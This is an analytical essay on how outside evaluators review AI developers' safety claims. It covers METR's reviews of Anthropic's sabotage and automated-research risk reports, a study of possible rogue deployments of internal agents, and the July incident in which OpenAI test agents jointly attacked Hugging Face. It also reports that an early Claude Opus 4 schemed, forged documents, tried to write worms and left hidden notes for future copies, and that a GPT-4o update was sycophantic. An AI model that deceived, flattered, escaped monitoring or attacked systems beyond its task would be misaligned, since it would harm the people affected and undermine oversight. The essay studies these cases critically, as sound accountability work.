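Anthropic shared its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11, 2026. METR sent back a draft review on February 25 and received a revised report on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and a second review with the same title covers the March one. In both, METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk is very low but not negligible, but says it would be less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

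The revision removed two of the eight significant issues and six of the 15 minor ones. One of the significant issues concerned how a model might acquire dangerous goals. Anthropic's argument had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR replied that other stages of training could also produce such goals. After the revision, METR raised two of its ratings for the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It changed its rating of the reasoning from having a significant issue to sufficient, and its agreement with the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". It did not change its ratings of any other claims.

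The other significant issue was that the draft did not clearly state which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR wanted testable claims. It removed this issue from its list after the revision, but Anthropic had met the request only in part, because METR still criticized a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks the model could complete in the summary of its March review. The March review doesn't quote the new wording, so readers can't tell what satisfied METR enough to drop the issue.

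Most of the minor changes tightened the argument. In two places, for example, METR had objected to a sentence because Anthropic had not explained its reasoning. Anthropic also published an answer it had given METR privately. It had described a test as unreliable without giving the score, and it confirmed to METR that the score was low. METR downgraded its objection, then removed it once the revised report included this information.

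Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. METR still listed this objection in March.

The six significant issues that remained were mostly about evidence. METR doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect harmful goals, partly because a model may recognise that a test scenario is artificial. Anthropic could not have resolved this doubt by editing the report.

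One unresolved issue looks much easier to fix. Anthropic's risk reports list the assumptions on which their conclusions depend, so that the company knows when it must reassess the risk. The 2025 report included the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, but the 2026 report left it out. METR asked Anthropic to restore it because another developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage, but the March version still omitted it.

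Anthropic may have had a good reason. Its February risk report says it expects other leading AI developers to use Opus 4.6 in some cases, so the company may no longer have been confident that the assumption was true. Neither organisation gives this explanation, and it would not answer METR's concern, because if the assumption no longer held, the report needed a stronger argument about sabotage at other developers.

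METR made nine recommendations in February and repeated them unchanged in March. They included extending automatic monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100% coverage, using more than one AI model for important checks, and finding a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous capabilities than a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had six days between receiving the draft review and sending back its revised report. That was enough time to correct an argument but not to build new tests, so the paired reviews can't show whether Anthropic later took this advice.

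### The case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research

METR's other pair of reviews covers the automated R&D section of the February 2026 risk report. The worry is that AI models could speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power within or between countries. If the models also had dangerous goals, they could cause catastrophic harm themselves. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models.

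METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic understands AI research better than other fields and uses it as an early warning for them.
2. Opus 4.6 cannot easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. The model is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
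4. The risk from automated R&D in any field is therefore very low.

METR agreed with steps 3 and 4 but was unsure that step 3 was enough to establish step 4. AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for step 1. It thought AI research was probably an early warning for other fields, but Anthropic had offered no comparison to support this.

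Step 2 depended mainly on the staff survey. Anthropic's usual tests had mostly become saturated, meaning the model scored too high for them to show its limits. METR had anticipated this problem in its pilot review of October 2025, where it recommended developing ways to estimate an upper limit on the abilities of models that could do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. It made a similar recommendation in March 2026, adding that such tests were still feasible. In its February report, Anthropic says it hopes to develop new methods for assessing R&D, but the report's summary gives no date.

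### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out tasks). Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. The other 11 chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

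The company then contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to the risk report, none of the participants believed that the model met the threshold. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing reply as a no.

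| Answer | At first | After follow-up, by METR's count | As Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 50% chance within three months | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

METR had previously made the same mistake. In its two reviews of the sabotage report, it criticised Anthropic for reporting "0 of 16" without mentioning the follow-up, but wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. The survey questions and further details about the follow-up that Anthropic supplied for the later review led METR to discover the missing reply.

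Correcting the count doesn't solve the larger problem with the lowest answer. If all 15 people believed the chance was 1%, they would have chosen "<50%", the same answer they would have chosen if they all believed it was 45%. The survey can't distinguish these cases, even with 1,500 people instead of 15.

This gap matters because Anthropic's argument relied on the model lacking the ability. A 45% chance that a model could replace an entry-level researcher would be hard to reconcile with the statement in the risk report's summary that the model is "far from" automating R&D. It would not mean a 45% chance of catastrophe, since many other things would have to go wrong. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

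METR made four other criticisms of the survey, the first of which it graded as significant and the rest as minor.

- **Calibration.** METR had run randomised trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity. They left it sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, especially when they have spent little time with a model.
- **Follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied higher risk. Someone who had underestimated the model after misreading the question would not have received a message. METR saw no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
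- **Wording.** The title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the opening lines told employees that their answers would help to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The crucial table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have nudged people towards lower estimates.
- **Sample size.** Sixteen responses are few, and METR asked for more in future, along with a better description of how much access each person had to the model and for how long.

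Asking staff was sensible once the tests no longer worked, because people who use a model every day can notice failures that no benchmark covers. Following up on surprising answers can also reveal that someone misunderstood the question. Anthropic also shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and results from its monitoring of the pace of model improvement. This material meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough to make it confident that the risk was very low.

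### What the promised revision would fix

METR began this review on March 6, 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and shared two versions of the finished review on April 27. METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to make two corrections.

The significant issue was that one survey respondent had never answered the question directly, and METR expected the revised report to make this clear. The minor issue was that the survey covered *modest* improvements to the scaffolding, but the report left out "modest" and so seemed to rule out more than the survey had covered. The revised report would include the word.

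Both corrections make the report's description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. The updated review retains the objections to the lowest answer, the follow-up, the wording and the sample, which only a new survey could have addressed by then. But Anthropic could have answered the objections about steps 1 and 4 in writing, although METR did not expect it to.

Unusually, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but did not think the original report proved it. METR (2026) writes that it would "likely disagree" with that conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. By April, however, METR also had results from its own evaluations, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

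This later, outside evidence affected how METR graded issues as well as its verdict. METR says that without it, it would probably have requested much more information and might have classed some issues as critical, a label it reserves for issues that would change the main conclusion. So the February report may not have justified its rating when Anthropic published it, even though METR found no critical issues in April. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had also announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

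### Anthropic's right to block publication

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either pair of reviews because the process was still a trial. Its nondisclosure agreement with METR also let the company review them before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. In the sabotage reviews, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The review of automated R&D had no redactions. In the 2025 pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information but would not need to approve METR's conclusions.

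Even an unused veto can influence a review, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no sign that METR did so here, since it plainly says in its summary that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared, though they would not have known what a blocked review contained. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact information but not veto the review.

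Anthropic also let METR quote the drafts and list the objections that each revision resolved. METR could have published two verdicts without this permission, but not the comparison that makes them useful.

### Checking the follow-through

METR advised readers to use its reviews of the versions it first received, because Anthropic had not yet published the revised reports. METR (2026) expected the public sabotage report to match the March 3 text closely in content, if not in exact wording, and expected something similar for the section on automated R&D. It promised another review if changes in either public version materially affected its opinions. METR does not confirm in either announcement that Anthropic published the revisions, so its lower count of issues is evidence only of what the company agreed to change.

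A list of changes in each risk report would make this easy to check. Anthropic already keeps one for its system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 opens with a changelog that records even a test score's correction from 70.7% to 70.6%. A similar entry in the risk report could show whether the company had corrected the survey result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reports the next survey, which asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations. One of them thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR had wanted a larger sample, but this one had only two more people than the last. The reported result doesn't show whether Anthropic added a lower answer option. "Strengths and limitations" is a more neutral description than the earlier survey's title, but staff may have seen different wording.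 METR had sent its list of disagreements only 13 days before the card came out, so Anthropic may have designed the survey before receiving it.

By August 2026, Anthropic's new risk report had found signs of acceleration in models' ability to automate R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is close to what METR had said Anthropic's argument overlooked. The finding supports METR's point that faster progress deserves attention before full automation arrives, but it doesn't show that METR persuaded Anthropic to look for acceleration, because the company was already monitoring for it when it wrote the February report.

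The August report also disclosed a serious problem in an area that METR had not reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The February risk report had listed the filters among the company's current protections against chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed that report's section on automated R&D and had separately reviewed the sabotage report, but not the two sections on weapons. Its agreement that the risk from automated R&D was very low therefore did not cover the filters.

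Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not done so and urged it to request one next time.

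## Private advice, restricted investigations and warnings before release

METR's reviews of gpt-oss and of Anthropic's risk reports left a record that outsiders can partly follow, but other advice to AI developers leaves much less of one. In early 2026 METR gave four companies private reports. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI let outside researchers study the attack but not its plans for preventing another. When someone warns a developer against a release, the public usually learns of it from the developer itself or from the press.

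### METR's private reports to four companies

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR studied whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

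METR first wrote a private report for each company, with tentative recommendations. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Readers can learn what METR thought of the risk across the industry, but they have no list of the changes it recommended to Meta or Google, so they can't check how either company responded.

The terms gave METR more freedom than it had in the gpt-oss case, where OpenAI had publication review. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

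But a company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, and readers can't tell from it whether a fifth company joined, read its private report and left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. A refused recommendation could easily be removed in the same way, because one company's decision not to extend its monitoring may make little difference to a conclusion about the whole industry.

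METR also says that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

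Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary good editing, but METR was deciding which claims were weak or marginal while hoping that the same companies would invite it back. One reader commented beneath the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That may be too strong, since a criticised company gains credibility from a respected evaluator. But METR needs a company's cooperation to examine its internal models, and the company can carry on without METR's assessment.

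### How private advice distorts a public count

Suppose someone collects every recommendation on the public record and works out the share that companies adopted. The result depends on which recommendations became public. Let *a* be the true share adopted, *p* the chance that an adopted recommendation becomes public, and *q* the chance that an unadopted one does. Then

public rate = *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*).

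If adopted and unadopted recommendations are equally likely to become public, the adoption rate among public recommendations matches the true rate. If evaluators make 100 recommendations and companies adopt 40, the true rate is 40%. But if half of the adopted ones (20) and only a fifth of the others (12) become public, the public rate is 20/32, or 63%.

Where the company controls disclosure, *p* is probably higher than *q*, because a company gains by announcing a weakness it has fixed and has commercial and security reasons to keep quiet about one it hasn't. The bias can be reversed if a company hides an improvement to its monitoring so that nobody learns how to evade it, while critics and former employees publicise the advice it refused. If the two chances in the example were swapped, the public rate would fall to 21%.

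When a company leaves silently, all of its recommendations drop out of the count. Suppose four companies each receive ten recommendations and adopt eight, seven, six and one of them. The overall adoption rate is 22/40, or 55%. If the last company leaves, the rate rises to 21/30, or 70%, although no company has changed its behaviour.

Softened advice is harder to correct for, because the stronger version may never be written down. Suppose an evaluator thinks that Alder, the invented developer from earlier, should monitor all its internal agents. Expecting a refusal, the evaluator asks Alder only to "consider expanding" its monitoring. Alder considers it, starts monitoring a few more agents and reports the recommendation as done. Even someone who could read the full private report would not learn what the evaluator had wanted to ask for. METR's admissions concern claims, redactions and the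 design of the pilot, and do not show that it weakened any recommendation, but an evaluator in the same position would have the same reason to weaken one.

### What OpenAI let outsiders investigate

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR responded by publicly proposing that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing those investigations.

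METR published the proposal on July 28 and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. METR and OpenAI were probably negotiating already, so the agreement was not necessarily a response to the proposal, but the proposal still gives a standard for judging the agreement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results of the investigation and an unusually full account of its terms. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR.

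| What METR proposed | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | No access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents; access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind the rest |
| Reading complete transcripts | About 285 selected transcripts at first, and about 1,300 in the end |
| Interviewing staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for the causes | Out of scope |
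| Judging whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI withheld the main model, explaining that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it also prevented the investigators from recreating the situation to find out what made the model misbehave.

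The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' actions and reasoning. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope.

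Within those limits, OpenAI responded to criticism. It had planned a two-day visit. After the team questioned in its first private report how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited the team back for two more days. The team noted in its second report that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI arranged a third visit with a much broader set. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the final data covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board they used to coordinate. The researchers published a timeline of their visits, which is how outsiders know that OpenAI followed this advice.

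OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from OpenAI. They say the public version notes any redactions important to their conclusions.

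The team also says it was aware that if its report made OpenAI regret inviting it, other developers might keep outsiders away from the next serious incident. This concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though the team stands by its substantive claims. It differs from an evaluator's ordinary wish to keep a client, because the public also loses if companies stop allowing investigations. But it would affect the text in much the same way, and readers have no harsher draft to compare with the published report.

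Critics objected that the team was too small and the period too short, and that nobody should call a report independent if its subject can redact it. Some compared the terms unfavourably with those of the NTSB, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. Others pointed out that the researchers had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. The researchers list this as a limitation and say they could not have done the work in the time without AI help.

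The objections are strongest on causes and remedies, which OpenAI excluded altogether. They are weaker on the sequence of events, because the team had most of the relevant records and could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report on the incident omitted the exact prompt its staff had used. The outside team did not see that report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

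### Whether OpenAI's new measures followed outside advice

In November 2026 OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

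These measures address what went wrong in July, but no public document connects them to a particular recommendation from METR. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes. Forlini reports that, on the day their report appeared, OpenAI said it had already improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use and was strengthening the isolation of models under test. Some of the work therefore began before the public could read any outside analysis. The private reports may have influenced it, but so may Hugging Face's account of the attack or OpenAI's internal investigation.

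OpenAI's September 28 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, match METR's proposal more closely. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI wrote that this kind of documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it included a section on investigating misalignment incidents. METR had asked for such investigations two months earlier. The resemblance makes it plausible that METR influenced the guidelines, but OpenAI had just had a serious incident and would have needed a procedure anyway.

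*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covered the incident and how to anticipate future ones. Painter, METR's president, testified on September 30, too late to have shaped the September guidelines, but his testimony could have influenced what OpenAI announced in November.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Private advice also depends on the employees who receive it. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, and Mikita Balesni had taken part in the company's inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

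OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific conduct. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

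The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with people at other companies. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes.

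The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have believed that he was doing his job while OpenAI believed that he had shared too much. Outsiders cannot judge who was right because the policies, the messages and the findings of the company's investigation are not public. Whoever was right, employees who don't know what OpenAI thinks Korbak did wrong may tell evaluators less, and may withhold even information that OpenAI would have been happy to share.

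The researchers ended the letter by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. They also asked it to support open discussion with outside safety organisations and to state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI's next announcement, five weeks later, related to several of these requests.

### From employee-like access to a pilot

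On September 12, 2026, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of them gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. The delay can protect the public if a finding would help attackers. But readers may then need an earlier version to see what the advice achieved, as they did with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

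OpenAI then announced the programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

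| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
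| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |

This fulfils only part of what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment, under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise. If the pilot is the whole programme, OpenAI will have narrowed its pledge before carrying it out.

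Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One reason to start small is that outsiders with the same access as employees could leak confidential information. A timetable for wider access would make it easier to check whether OpenAI follows through. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

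The rules for conversations partly provide the clarity that the dismissed researchers requested. OpenAI pre-approves certain employees to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, though it can ask to speak to more people. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules are clearer for employees, but more restrictive than the open exchange that Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve. One of Apollo's tasks is to test whether OpenAI's monitoring could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt at subversion.

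Some of the terms should produce a better record of refusals. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. If the assessors use these rights, the public will be able to count refusals that would otherwise stay private. Transluce will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above management will see what OpenAI redacts.

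The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, and OpenAI let METR publish a detailed account of the model's behaviour in August. Transluce could not publish comparable results under its November agreement, even if it found the same problem.

### A warning against deploying Claude Opus 4

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that third-party assessments help inform its decisions about deploying powerful systems. Cases where such advice stops a release outright are hard to find. A company that holds back a model after a warning has no product to explain and no duty to mention the warning. In most known cases, the company released some version of the product anyway.

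Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived at high rates when this helped it reach a goal. The model tried to write self-propagating computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the version, either to the public or within the company. Anthropic described the findings and the advice in the system card it published with the finished model in May 2025.

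Anthropic agreed that the early version behaved badly. It said this was because the model was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user writes anything. Apollo's tests had used such prompts to tell the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic trained the model further to correct this and released a later version.

Anthropic followed Apollo's advice on public release, in that it did not release the version Apollo had tested. It changed the model until it judged that Apollo's objection no longer applied, which is often the right response to a warning about an unfinished product. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the same tests on the final model. It relied on similar tests of its own, which indicated that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with other released models.

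Anthropic's diagnosis was plausible, because a model that obeys every instruction will also obey an instruction to be ruthless. Repeating Apollo's tests would have checked whether the diagnosis was complete. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice that reflected badly on its work. Outsiders know what Apollo advised and how Anthropic replied, which is more than they know in most cases, but not whether Apollo would have withdrawn its objection to the final model.

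### Testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update

OpenAI overruled a vaguer warning in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their ideas, including harmful ones. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI explained the decision the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because users in the trial had liked the model, and later said this was the wrong decision.

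These testers worked within OpenAI's own process and reported a doubt without asking for a particular change, so their report was closer to a finding than a recommendation. The doubt was a reason to look further, and OpenAI could have delayed the update while it worked out what they had noticed, though a launch team can reasonably hesitate to stop a release because a few people dislike a model's tone. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, and to let some users opt in to early testing.

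The public knows about the testers' doubts because the update failed visibly. If testers had also doubted nine earlier updates that caused no trouble, OpenAI would have had little reason to report it. The case shows that overruling testers can be a mistake, but not how often their doubts are justified. Readers also can't tell how many testers objected or how strongly, because the only account is the company's.

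### The advisers who opposed adult content

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Its eight members study subjects such as mental health and child development, and OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its decisions. On the same day, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI discussed it with them in January. The members' worries included emotional dependence on the chatbot and access by minors. According to the newspaper, OpenAI still intended to go ahead, although it had already missed its December date.

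At that point OpenAI had overruled the advice. An advisory council has no veto, and a company can reasonably decide that adults should be free to choose such material. The members' concern about minors was harder to dismiss, because it depended on whether OpenAI could reliably tell adults from children. Later that spring the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely, after staff and investors also raised concerns.

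The council got the result it had wanted, but the reports don't establish that it caused that result. OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time and had several reasons to drop this one. The evidence for the council's position is also weaker than for Apollo's. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in a system card, while the council's objections reached the public through journalists. There were no public minutes or written recommendation to compare with OpenAI's decision.

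## How safety frameworks change between versions, and which changes are announced

Private advice leaves few traces, but anyone with an old version of a safety framework can compare it with the new one and find commitments that the developer narrowed without announcing it. The reader picks a commitment in the old version, finds the passage in the new version that covers the same practice, and checks whether the developer now has to do less.

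A small change in wording can remove a commitment. Google DeepMind wrote in one version of its safety framework that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", and in the next that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind could continue red-teaming as before, but it could now also stop without breaking a promise.

To tell whether a change was also a silent revision, the reader needs the developer's own account of what it changed, as well as the two versions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI compared versions for two developers and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. It also warned that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation without a changelog. In September 2026, Zhu turned this kind of comparison into a measurement.

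### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers. Five of the developers had issued only one version, and the other seven had issued revisions that formed 19 consecutive pairs. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of these pairs, including commitments that appear only in the later text. Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for most of the pairs Zhu left out.

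Zhu counted commitments of any strength, from "must" to "may", and sorted them into nine categories. Six concern evidence about risk:

- which dangers the developer will test for
- when it must test, and what result crosses a threshold
- how it tests
- whether outsiders take part
- what it publishes
- what a given result obliges it to do

The other three are governance, security and mitigation.

Zhu then coded each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or added. A change is *material* if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts, because the developer had committed to every item on the list, whereas a list that begins with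 "for example" only illustrates a rule. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

Finally, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone.

| Code | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta lists its response to a "high" risk as changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
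| Partially announced | The commitment or its general class changed, but not how | Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" when it moves its reviews from every six months to every twelve |
| Silent | Nothing about this change | Anthropic drops a promise to keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards |
| No changelog | Nothing, because the developer published no account | All four xAI revisions |

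Let *A*, *P* and *S* be the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes in a revision, and let *M* be their total. Zhu calculates two silent revision rates:

strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate counts a vague mention of a change as no mention, and the lenient rate counts it as a full mention. Neither rate exists for xAI. Both are zero for a revision with a redline, because the reader can see every edit.

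### A worked example from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, and *Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it on April 2. On its policy page, Anthropic explained the two clarifications that readers had prompted and described the other changes as smaller edits "for style and clarity".

Zhu traced 61 commitments across this revision. Anthropic kept 56, weakened four and added one. The redline marks all five material changes, so both rates are 0%.

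Zhu then used only Anthropic's two prose accounts, the entry on the policy page and the changelog inside the document, and not the redline. Anthropic announces three of the five changes in these accounts. The changelog gives the topic of a fourth, how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not the direction of the change. Neither account mentions the fifth, a change to the comparison that decides whether a risk report must cover an internal model.

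| | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | (1 + 1) / 5 | 40% |
| Lenient | 1 / 5 | 20% |

With only five changes, these percentages are very rough. The 95% interval that Zhu uses elsewhere would run from about 12% to 77% for the strict rate. The example still shows how much a redline adds, though readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter. This one marks 15 passages, of which six are editorial and nine produce the five material changes. Anthropic also doesn't say anywhere whether the two poorly announced changes made the policy stronger or weaker.

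### How much change developers announce

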